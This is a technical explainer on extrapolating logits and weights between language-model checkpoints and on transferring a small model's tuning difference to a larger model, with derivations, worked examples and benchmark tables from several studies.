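The first equation also says that exp(r/β) equals Z(x) × p_β / p_start. Substituting this into the second introduces a factor of Z(x)^λ, which is the same for every answer and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves

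p_β/λ(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × [p_β(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]^λ

The formula no longer contains the reward, so we can compute it from the two models' probabilities alone. Its logarithm is log p_start + λ (log p_β − log p_start), plus a constant, which is the usual line through the two checkpoints.

If a developer trained with β = 0.1, λ = 2 corresponds to a penalty of 0.05 and λ = 10 to 0.01. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a stronger penalty of 0.2. Negative values of λ give the best model for the opposite reward.

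The derivation assumes that training reached its optimum, but real runs don't reach it. It also treats λ as dividing the KL penalty, so λ has no such meaning for the many recent reinforcement learning runs without one. Where the derivation does apply, extrapolation has the same effect as a weaker penalty, so it doesn't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, λ = 2 gives the longer answers that a weaker penalty would have allowed.

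### Whole answers and single tokens

The equation describes whole answers, and nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer to rescale them. Liu, Guo and colleagues apply it to one token at a time instead. After the text so far, h, the program rescales by a sum over the vocabulary:

Z(h) = Σᵤ p_start(u | h) × [p_aligned(u | h) / p_start(u | h)]^λ

The product of the resulting token probabilities has the right numerator for the whole answer, but its denominator is the product of the Z(h) values along that answer. The exact formula uses the same denominator for every answer to a prompt, so the two agree only if the product of the Z(h) values is the same for every answer. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of this for a closely related method, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, finds the same condition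 for training updates that apply a KL penalty to each token.

At λ = 1, every Z(h) is 1 and the problem disappears. When λ is above 1, Z(h) increases with the disagreement between the two models. The token-by-token method therefore gives too little probability to answers with many positions where the models disagree.

For example, suppose an answer can begin with A, which always leads to the same ending, or with B, which can end well or badly. Alignment training has made the good ending after B more likely without changing how often the model begins with B.

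| Answer | Start | Aligned | Exact, λ = 2 | Token by token, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 26.5% | 50% |
| B, good ending | 5% | 25% | 66.2% | 45% |
| B, bad ending | 45% | 25% | 7.4% | 5% |

At the first token, the two checkpoints have the same probabilities, so the logit difference is zero and no λ can change the choice. The exact solution begins with B almost three quarters of the time, because B now leads to a much better ending on average. The token-by-token method makes the good ending more likely only after the model has chosen B.

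To correct the first choice, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the total weight of everything that could follow it, which here is 1 after A and 2.78 after B. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives this look-ahead factor for the special case where the start checkpoint gives every token the same probability. Extrapolating token by token is then the same as sampling the aligned model at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), low temperature favours tokens with several mediocre continuations, while the exact method favours tokens with a few very likely ones. The difference shrinks towards the end of the answer and vanishes at the last token, because nothing follows it.

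Looking ahead takes a lot of compute. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) tested sampling methods meant to reach the exact distribution in this special case and found that they don't reach it with realistic amounts of compute. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead adds the output of a value function, which estimates the reward of the finished answer from an unfinished one. This method requires a reward and further training, and its KL penalty still applies to each token separately.

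### Extrapolated models against retrained ones

Liu, Guo and colleagues checked how much the approximation matters by also training models at the penalties that extrapolation was meant to imitate. For their simplest test, they fine-tuned T5-small, a small Google model, to summarize news articles. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a penalty of 0.1 and a reward that depended only on length. A summary of 40 to 50 tokens scored 0, and any other scored −1.

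The extrapolated models earned about the same rewards as the retrained ones and wrote summaries of similar length. Like retraining with a weaker penalty, extrapolation raised the reward but lowered summary quality, because a model can score well on this reward by copying the article and stopping after 45 tokens.

A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model fitted to human preferences. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried λ = 2, 5 and 10, and retrained the model with penalties of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Raising λ above 1 increased the win rate, and results from the retrained models confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. For a second model, trained with DPO, the same procedure indicated that λ should be below 1.

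The win rates of extrapolated and retrained models stayed close even above λ = 1, but the probabilities they assigned to summaries diverged. Liu, Guo and colleagues measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between extrapolated and retrained models widened as λ grew, and the researchers concede that the approximation is no longer good above 1. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for choosing a penalty than for replacing a model retrained with that penalty.

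Large multiples also damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still gave a warning, but with words run together. A version of PaLM 2, trained to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding claims, did this well at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word, with stray numbers and characters between them.

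Smaller multiples also did little for Zephyr. In a sweep from λ = 0 to 2, no value scored much higher on MT-Bench than λ = 1. This fits the ExPO result for the same model, where extrapolating the weights barely raised the score.

### Results with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test, using a design that avoids storing two full models. They added one layer at the bottom of the network and trained only that layer, with DPO on UltraFeedback. Most of the computation still happens twice, because during generation the program runs the text through the network once with the extra layer and once without it, then combines the two sets of logits.

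AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard (a set of difficult user requests) both measure win rates, and the AlpacaEval figures here are length-controlled. The judge was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

| Model and test | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.6 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 3.1 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench second turn | 6.43 | 7.13 | 7.31 | 7.04 |
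| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 57.0 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 54.3 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 8.3 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 5.4 | 25.7 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench second turn | 7.01 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.2 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 |

Part of Llama's large gain on Arena-Hard may come from longer answers, because that score has no length correction. On AlpacaEval, its raw win rate rose by 3.2 points between λ = 1 and λ = 2, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.4 points. Qwen's gain on AlpacaEval remained after the correction. Two smaller models in the same study, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, improved little or got worse on the length-controlled score.

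Most of the losses continue a decline that began with DPO, as with the alignment tax in the ExPO experiments. The exception is Llama's GSM8K score, which rose up to the aligned checkpoint at λ = 1 and then fell below its starting point.

Zhu and colleagues attribute Qwen's trouble with second turns to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations. λ can change during a conversation, so they lowered it from 2 in the first turn to 0.3 in the second. The second-turn score was then 7.71, compared with 5.58 when λ stayed at 2. Doing the same with extrapolated weights would require switching models between turns.

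### How an unlikely token takes over

The broken words at high λ plausibly come from the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and alignment training moved a little probability from the first to the other two.

| Token | Start | Aligned (λ = 1) | Aligned ÷ start | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
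| Rare | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Each increase of 1 in λ multiplies every probability by the token's ratio and rescales the results to sum to 1. For λ = 2, the products are 0.417, 0.519 and 0.25, which add up to 1.186, so the rare token's probability is 0.25 / 1.186, or 0.21.

Extrapolation depends on the ratio of a token's probabilities before and after training. The rare token rose from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase, while the second token gained more probability, 6 points, but grew by a smaller factor. By λ = 3 the rare token is the most likely choice, although the aligned model would pick it only one time in twenty.

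This is what a developer wants if the rare token begins a refusal that training had only started to teach. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at any given point, and training puts little pressure on their ratios to stay near 1. Suppose a nonsense token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The aligned model will almost never produce it, so the change does no harm at λ = 1. At λ = 2 its weight before rescaling is one in a thousand, and at λ = 3 it is 1, equal to the total weight of the whole vocabulary at λ = 1.

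A plausibility cut-off prevents this by removing every token whose aligned probability is less than a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold in the example is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the rare token is removed, and at λ = 3 the other two have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.05 and the rare token just stays in. The cut-off has to use the aligned model's probabilities, because after extrapolation to λ = 3 the rare token is the most likely one.

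The cut-off removes unlikely tokens even when they would begin something useful. If the aligned model starts a refusal 4% of the time and its most likely first token has a probability of 60%, a fraction of 0.1 removes every token below 6%, which rules out that refusal at every λ.

### Where the cut-off came from

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced this form of the cut-off for a method that compares a large model with a small one. Small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones, so the method searches for text that is much more likely under the large "expert" than under the small "amateur". In one pairing, the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur had 125 million.

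The original method ranks tokens only by the ratio of their expert probability to their amateur probability, which is the limit of extrapolation as λ goes to infinity. In one example, the token "NetMessage" had a higher ratio than the sensible continuations because its probability was 3 in a billion under the expert but 8 in 100 trillion under the amateur. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues removed their cut-off, which used a fraction of 0.1, the text's MAUVE score dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE compares generated text with human writing on a scale from 0 to 1.

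The cut-off also solves a problem with tokens that both models give a very high probability. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability close to 1, so its ratio was also close to 1 and it ranked below bad continuations. The cut-off leaves "orn" as the only candidate. Extrapolation at a finite λ needs the cut-off less, because a token with a ratio of 1 keeps its high probability as a starting weight.

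An older method had already combined subtraction with a different cut-off. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 with two fine-tuned copies, an expert trained on harmless online comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones:

s = s_base + α (s_expert − s_anti-expert)

Before adding the difference, the program keeps only the smallest set of tokens that together account for at least 90% of the base model's probability. If the aligned model in the three-token example were the base, this rule would drop the rare token, because the other two account for 95% of the probability.

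Liu, Sap and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Unmodified GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. Using the expert and anti-expert together, with α = 2, lowered this share to 13% and raised perplexity, measured by a larger model, from 25 to 32.

They also tried the method without the expert, using GPT-2 itself in its place:

s = (1 + α) s_base − α s_anti-expert

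This is extrapolation to λ = 1 + α along a line that starts at the toxic model and passes through GPT-2. At λ = 3, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 19%, and perplexity rose to 52. The two-sided version probably did better because both copies had learned the style of online comments, and subtracting one copy's logits from the other's cancels that style.

Moving away from one behaviour also didn't reliably produce its opposite. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, subtracting a model trained on negative film reviews made only 4% of continuations positive. Adding a positive expert and using a larger α raised the share to 36%.

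### Contrastive decoding and reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the pure ratio with the extrapolation formula, using the amateur in place of the start checkpoint:

s = (1 + β) s_expert − β s_amateur

Here β is the strength of the subtraction, so λ = 1 + β. The tests used untuned models from Meta's first LLaMA family, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and a cut-off fraction of 0.1. Each prompt contained eight worked examples before the GSM8K problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

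| Multiple | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| λ = 1.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| λ = 1.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| λ = 2 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The gains were large for a method that needs no training, but the useful range of λ was narrow. By λ = 2, the largest model scored below its baseline. O'Brien and Lewis also found that the cut-off fraction made little difference below λ = 2.

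Logit subtraction did not help on every kind of question. At λ = 1.5 the 65B model lost about 2 points on two tests of factual recall and stayed level on MATH, a harder set of problems. The 30B model lost 3.6 points on a test of common sense. In 100 GSM8K answers that O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand, logit subtraction reduced misunderstandings and missing steps but raised arithmetic errors from four to eight. It also slightly lowered accuracy on bare multiplication and subtraction problems.

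Their explanation is that subtraction favours skills the expert has and the amateur lacks, such as planning a solution, but doesn't help with problems that are too hard for both. The choice of amateur can also reverse the result. A fully trained 7B amateur lowered the 65B model's score to 49.9, but a checkpoint of the same amateur from about a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0.

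These experiments mostly used models without instruction tuning, and the best solved only about half of GSM8K, so the size of the gains is now of historical interest. The one tuned model that O'Brien and Lewis tried improved only from 16.4% to 17.4%.

Later work has concentrated on finding an amateur that needs less compute or is more useful. *LightReasoner* (2025) points out that the method needs two models at every step and a large gap in ability between them, and uses the contrast to train the expert instead. DoLa avoids the need for a second model by taking the amateur's logits from an earlier layer of the expert. *PruneCD* (2025) found that these logits can be too flat for subtraction to correct factual errors, and got a better amateur by removing some of the expert's layers. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares four ways of making an amateur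 for audio models, including one that subtracts only when the expert is uncertain.

The formula has hardly changed. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses the same expression and cut-off as O'Brien and Lewis. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) speeds up decoding by having a small model draft several tokens, which the program then checks together against the combined probabilities.

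### Why extrapolated weights and logits come apart

Extrapolating weights and extrapolating logits agree for as long as the network responds linearly to its weights. Let f(θ) be the logits that a network with weights θ produces for some text, and Δ the weight difference. Near the start checkpoint,

f(θ₀ + λΔ) = f(θ₀) + λa + λ²b + higher-order terms

where a is the first-order effect of the full weight difference and b is the second-order effect. Extrapolating logits multiplies the whole difference between the checkpoints by λ, including the curved part:

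s₀ + λ (s₁ − s₀) = f(θ₀) + λ (a + b + higher-order terms)

If we ignore the higher-order terms, the gap between the two is (λ² − λ)b. It is zero at both checkpoints, 0.75b at λ = 1.5, 2b at λ = 2 and 90b at λ = 10.

If a logit is the product of two weights that both rise from 1.0 to 1.1 in training, the logit rises from 1.00 to 1.21. At λ = 2, extrapolating the weights gives 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and extrapolating the logit gives 1 + 2 × 0.21 = 1.42. At λ = 10, the results are 4.00 and 3.10. The difference at λ = 2 would be hard to notice in generated text, but at λ = 10 the token's odds would be about 2.5 times as high with extrapolated weights as with the extrapolated logit.

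How far one can extrapolate before the gap matters depends on the type of training. Measurements by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the higher-order effects are small after reinforcement learning and large after SFT. A developer who extrapolates from a base model through an SFT checkpoint will therefore probably get different models from the two methods, even at modest multiples.

The β/λ argument directly supports only the logit version, since it concerns probabilities, not weights. Combining weights scored lower than combining logits in the Zephyr sweep, but higher in the RELEX comparison. With logit extrapolation, the plausibility cut-off needs no extra model run, because the program already has the aligned model's probabilities. To apply the cut-off with extrapolated weights, the developer would have to run the aligned checkpoint alongside the new model, losing the advantage of running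 only one model.

Neither method is guaranteed to match what further training would do. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this for logits. They trained a 4B Qwen model on a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions, extrapolated from the base model through the step-5,000 checkpoint, and compared the result with real later checkpoints. The KL divergence between the step-5,000 and step-20,000 models was 12.69 nats. Extrapolating to λ = 3 reduced it to 0.67 nats.

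The best multiple for predicting step 10,000 was 2, as expected if the model moved at a steady rate. For step 20,000 it was 3 instead of the expected 4, perhaps because the learning rate fell during the run. The model was still moving in much the same direction, but more slowly.

Oh and colleagues use the extrapolated probabilities to weight training examples rather than to generate text. Wrong solutions share many steps with right ones, so lowering the probability of wrong ones for too long also damages the right ones. Their method reduces the influence of a wrong solution as soon as extrapolation predicts that its probability will fall. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Even extrapolating by a multiple of 11 gave better results than not extrapolating, probably because the method never samples tokens from the extrapolated model.

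## Carrying a small model's logit difference to a large model, and enlarging it

Extrapolating logits between two versions of one model requires a tuned version of that model. For a very large model there may not be one, because tuning costs too much or because the owner keeps the weights private. Proxy transfer takes the logit difference from a small model instead:

s = s_large + λ (s_small tuned − s_small untuned)

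For each token, the program runs the large untuned model and both small models on the same text, adds λ times the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits, and samples a token from the result. It then appends that token to the text for all three models. Liu, Han and colleagues, who call the method proxy-tuning, used λ = 1 in their main experiments.

Proxy transfer gives a model that nobody trained, even at λ = 1, unlike extrapolation between two versions of one model. A developer therefore has to test how well the small model's logit difference transfers at λ = 1 before increasing λ.

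### Lending tuning or lending scale

At λ = 1 we can group the terms in two ways:

s = s_large + (s_small tuned − s_small untuned)

s = s_small tuned + (s_large − s_small untuned)

The bracket in the first line is the tuning difference, which applies the small model's tuning to the large model. The bracket in the second line is the scale difference, which adds the effect of the large model's extra pretraining to the small tuned model. The two sums are equal, but doubling one bracket has a different effect from doubling the other.

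*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the sum with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large untuned model has the facts but may continue with his year of birth instead of a place. The small tuned model answers with the wrong place. The logits in this table are made up to fit the example, with probabilities in brackets.

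| Next token | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Sum | Tuning difference doubled | Scale difference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (right) | 2.0 (26%) | 1.0 (19%) | 3.0 (37%) | 4.0 (84%) | 6.0 (88%) | 5.0 (94%) |
| Shanghai | 0.0 (4%) | 1.5 (31%) | 3.5 (61%) | 2.0 (11%) | 4.0 (12%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| 1955 | 3.0 (71%) | 2.0 (51%) | 0.0 (2%) | 1.0 (4%) | −1.0 (0%) | 2.0 (5%) |

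Doubling the tuning difference nearly rules out the year but leaves the odds of Paris against Shanghai at about 7 to 1. Doubling the scale difference raises those odds to about 90 to 1 and hardly affects the year. A developer would therefore enlarge the tuning difference to get better-behaved answers, or the scale difference to improve factual accuracy.

### When the difference carries over

Proxy transfer assumes that tuning would have changed the large model's logits the same way it changed the small model's. To justify adding the small model's logit difference to the large model's logits, Mitchell and colleagues use the exact solution for KL-penalized training, with the small model's implicit reward as the reward and the large untuned model as the starting checkpoint. But any two language models with the same vocabulary define an implicit reward, so this algebra can't show that the large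 model would have learned the same one.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, give a condition for exact recovery. If the wanted model's logits differ from the large model's by a fixed multiple λ of the small models' difference, using that λ recovers the wanted model. If the relationship isn't linear, no λ does. Suppose that tuning the large model would raise token A by 2 and token B by 1, while tuning the small model raised both by 1. Then λ = 2 is right for A and λ = 1 is right for B, so no single λ is right for both.

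Generating one token at a time adds a further error. The token-by-token method is exact at λ = 1 when it uses two versions of one model, but with three models the untuned models' probabilities don't cancel, so the method is approximate even at λ = 1.

### A 7B model's tuning on Llama 2 70B

Liu, Han and colleagues tested the sum on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family. The tuning difference was between the 7B chat and base models, and the large model was the untuned 70B. They repeated the test with a 7B model Meta had trained further on Python code, and with 7B models they had fine-tuned themselves on trivia questions or GSM8K. All figures here are percentages, and higher is better except for toxicity.

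| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B with the 7B difference | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| CodexEval, code model | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
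| DS-1000, code model | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA, trivia model | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K, maths model | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Over the first five rows, adding the small model's logit difference closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models. This average overstates the benefit because the untuned model scored so low. It received no worked examples and mostly failed to address the questions. In the contrastive decoding experiments, an older LLaMA model of similar size solved half of GSM8K with eight examples in each prompt.

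Combining the 7B chat model with the untuned 70B model closed 31% of the gap in score between the 7B chat model and the tuned 70B model on GSM8K, and 70% on AlpacaFarm. It also required running a model ten times as large.

On code, the large model raised the 7B code model's CodexEval score by 1.8 points but lowered its DS-1000 score by 3. When Llama 2 13B was the large model, both scores fell. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialized. The code model had also received much more training after the base model than a chat model usually does, so its logit difference was less likely to fit a larger model.

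Adding the small model's logit difference beat direct tuning on only one test, the written TruthfulQA answers. At 70B, 92.3% of the answers were true with proxy transfer, compared with 85.8% with direct tuning, and only slightly fewer were informative. Direct tuning may overwrite some of the large model's knowledge by changing its weights, which proxy transfer leaves unchanged.

#### Which tokens change

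Liu, Han and colleagues compared the 13B model's token probabilities before and after adding the logit difference. In GSM8K solutions, adding it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

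The difference can also transfer a rigid format. Each solution in the GSM8K fine-tuning data ended with four hash symbols and the answer. Only the small model was fine-tuned on this data, but over 99.7% of the combined models' solutions ended the same way.

The last test used GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. Its interface returned log-probabilities for only five tokens, which was enough for multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on news articles retrieved for those questions, and its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the logit difference between the trained and original Llama to GPT-3.5 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though Llama was less accurate than GPT-3.5 both before and after training.

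### Separating the size of pretraining from the size of tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used the same sum, which they call emulated fine-tuning, to test which abilities depend on the size of the pretrained model and which on the size of the tuned one. Up-scaling adds a small model's tuning difference to a large base model, and down-scaling adds a large model's tuning difference to a small base model. Down-scaling completes the experiment but has little practical use, because it requires running the large tuned model anyway.

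They tested the first two Llama generations and Falcon, an open model family with versions up to 180B, on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied. Up-scaling produced about 67% of the gain in factuality from the small tuned model to the large one, but only about 30% of the gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling produced about 30% of the gain in factuality and about 73% of the gain in helpfulness.

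This supports the common view that models learn most of their facts in pretraining. It also casts doubt on the assumption behind proxy transfer, that tuning changes small and large models in the same way. If that were true, helpfulness would have depended less on the size of the model that the tuning difference came from.

Mitchell and colleagues also mixed two tuning differences, one from a 7B model trained only to be helpful and one from a 7B model trained only to be harmless. Changing the proportions smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness. Applying the mixture to a 70B base model gave a better trade-off than applying it to the 7B base model.

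#### Amplifying the scale difference

In their amplification experiment, Mitchell and colleagues multiplied the scale difference:

s = s_small tuned + β (s_large − s_small untuned)

Here β multiplies the logit difference, so it is not the β of the KL penalty. The small tuned model was Llama 2 7B Chat, and the large untuned model was Llama 2 70B. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises.

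| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| 7B chat | 12.8% |
| 70B base | 20.7% |
| Combined, β = 1 | 22.0% |
| Combined, β = 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Combined, β = 1.5 | 25.6% |
| 70B chat | 28.0% |

At β = 1.5 the combination closed 84% of the gap between the two chat models, but it solved only about six more problems than at β = 1. On the Reddit questions, raising β reduced factual errors but made the answers less helpful, though still more helpful than the 7B chat model's. The small model provides all the tuning in this sum, so when β is large, an untuned model's predictions can outweigh that tuning.

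The scale difference can also be very large for tokens to which both base models assign low probability. This makes rare tokens too likely, as also happens with two versions of one model. Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving the small tuned model's logits unchanged for such tokens. At β = 1, the best setting reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, and stricter settings increased them.

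*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) adds the scale difference both during and after the small model's training. It sets the weight to 0.8. According to the paper, too large a weight during training makes the small model rely on the large one, learn less from its own data and absorb the large model's noise.

### What three models cost

Proxy transfer can add few arithmetic operations. Running a large model with N parameters and two small models with n parameters each takes about (N + 2n)/N times as many operations as running the large model alone. For a 70B model and two 7B models, this is 1.2 times as many.

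Running time can increase much more than computation does. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, timed Llama 2 13B with a pair of 1.1B models, which should add only 17% to the computation. The combination took 2.36 times as long as the 13B model alone, because several models had to run and exchange results for every token.

Speculative decoding recovers much of this time. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the two untuned models check the whole draft at once. If the combined probabilities would have produced a different token, the program goes back to that point. Most drafted tokens are kept, because the small tuned model usually picks the same token as the combination. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 at 7B and 70B, drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second, with the same output. An ordinary 70B model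 without drafting ran at 9.3.

### Enlarging the tuning difference

Liu, Han and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions. The share of true answers rose over the whole range, but the share of informative answers peaked at λ = 0.4. Instruction tuning had trained the small model both to address the question and to decline when unsure. A small λ was enough to make the large model address the question, and raising λ further mostly made it decline more often. TruthfulQA counts a refusal as true, so a developer who looked only at truthfulness would choose the largest λ available.

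The best multiple also depends on the task. Fan and colleagues compared fixed λ values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and found that results varied considerably across tasks, so they looked for a way to choose λ without tuning it on each one.

### A separate multiple for every token

A fixed λ applies the small model's tuning equally to every word. Fan and colleagues argue that a solution to a maths problem may need a lot of it at one step and very little at the next. Their method, dynamic logits fusion, chooses a new λ for each token so that the large model's probabilities move about as far as the small model's did. Writing L for the large model's probabilities, L′ for the combined ones, and S and S′ for the small model's before and after tuning, it picks the λ that minimizes

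[KL(L′ ‖ L) − KL(S′ ‖ S)]² + [KL(L ‖ L′) − KL(S ‖ S′)]²

The program tries up to 20 values for each token, which takes little extra time because they all use the same three sets of logits. The chosen values generally lie between 0 and 2, so the method enlarges the difference at some tokens and shrinks it at others.

Suppose there are two candidate tokens and tuning moved the small model from 50% to 73% on the first, a logit difference of 1. If the large model gives that token 5%, adding the difference once raises it to 12.5%, which is a smaller change in KL divergence than tuning caused in the small model. The rule would give a λ of about 1.5, which raises it to 19%. The rule therefore enlarges the difference more when the large model is confident in the other token, which could do harm if that confidence is justified.

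The table shows scores for Llama 2 13B with logit differences added from 7B models tuned on each task. The news summary scores measure overlap with reference summaries, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | 13B untuned | 7B tuned | 13B, λ = 1 | 13B, λ per token | 13B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
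| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| News summaries | 8.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Average | 29.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 47.8 |

Choosing λ for each token improved every score, but only TriviaQA rose by 2 points or more. Fan and colleagues say that their method closes 96.4% of the gap to the tuned 13B model, but they get this figure by dividing the method's average score by the tuned model's, which includes what the untuned model could already do. The method closed about 90% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 13B models, and about 54% of the gap between the tuned 7B models and the tuned 13B model.

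Adding the logit difference computed with a 1.1B model instead of the 7B one made the 13B model worse at some tasks than it was without tuning. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 46.1 to 31.5 at λ = 1 and to 37.1 with a separate λ for each token. Its MMLU score fell from 51.3 to 39.9 and 48.3, respectively. Adjusting λ for each token reduced these losses, but it can't correct a difference that points in the wrong direction.

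### Training the large model on an enlarged difference

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, avoid running three models by training the large one to reproduce the small model's difference. For each prompt and answer in a dataset, training minimizes

(1 / answer length) × [ γ log (p_large / p_large start) − log (p_small aligned / p_small start) ]²

The first logarithm measures how far the large model has moved from its start checkpoint, and the second measures how far alignment moved the small model. The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio is 1/γ times the small model's, so 1/γ plays the role of λ. Most of the main experiments use γ = 0.1, so the target is ten times the small model's log-ratio.

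At λ = 10, the models that extrapolated logits during generation wrote broken text. Training is probably safer because the loss covers only answers already in the dataset, so it never raises the probability of nonsense tokens. The large model may also stop well short of the target. The formula omits the term that makes probabilities sum to one, so at λ = 10 there may be no model that matches the target exactly.

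The small models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table compares large models that learned from them with large models given the same DPO training directly. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and GPT-4o mini judged both tests.

| Large model | Test | Start | Its own DPO | Small model's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, basic SFT | AlpacaEval | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
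| Qwen2 7B, basic SFT | Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 37.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

The gains had few side effects on other benchmarks. Qwen2 7B Instruct lost half a point on MMLU and a point on a Chinese equivalent, kept its GSM8K score and gained 6 points on TruthfulQA. Training on the rejected answers in UltraFeedback instead of the preferred ones still raised its Arena-Hard score by about 6 points, so most of the signal seems to come from the small model's logit difference rather than the quality of the training text.

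#### The amplification effect

Zhu, He and colleagues report that large models gain more from transferred alignment than the small models it came from, and say they can't explain why. On Arena-Hard, DPO raised the small Qwen2 Instruct model from 2.4% to 4.0%, a gain of 1.6 points, while the large model that learned from it gained 9.9 points.

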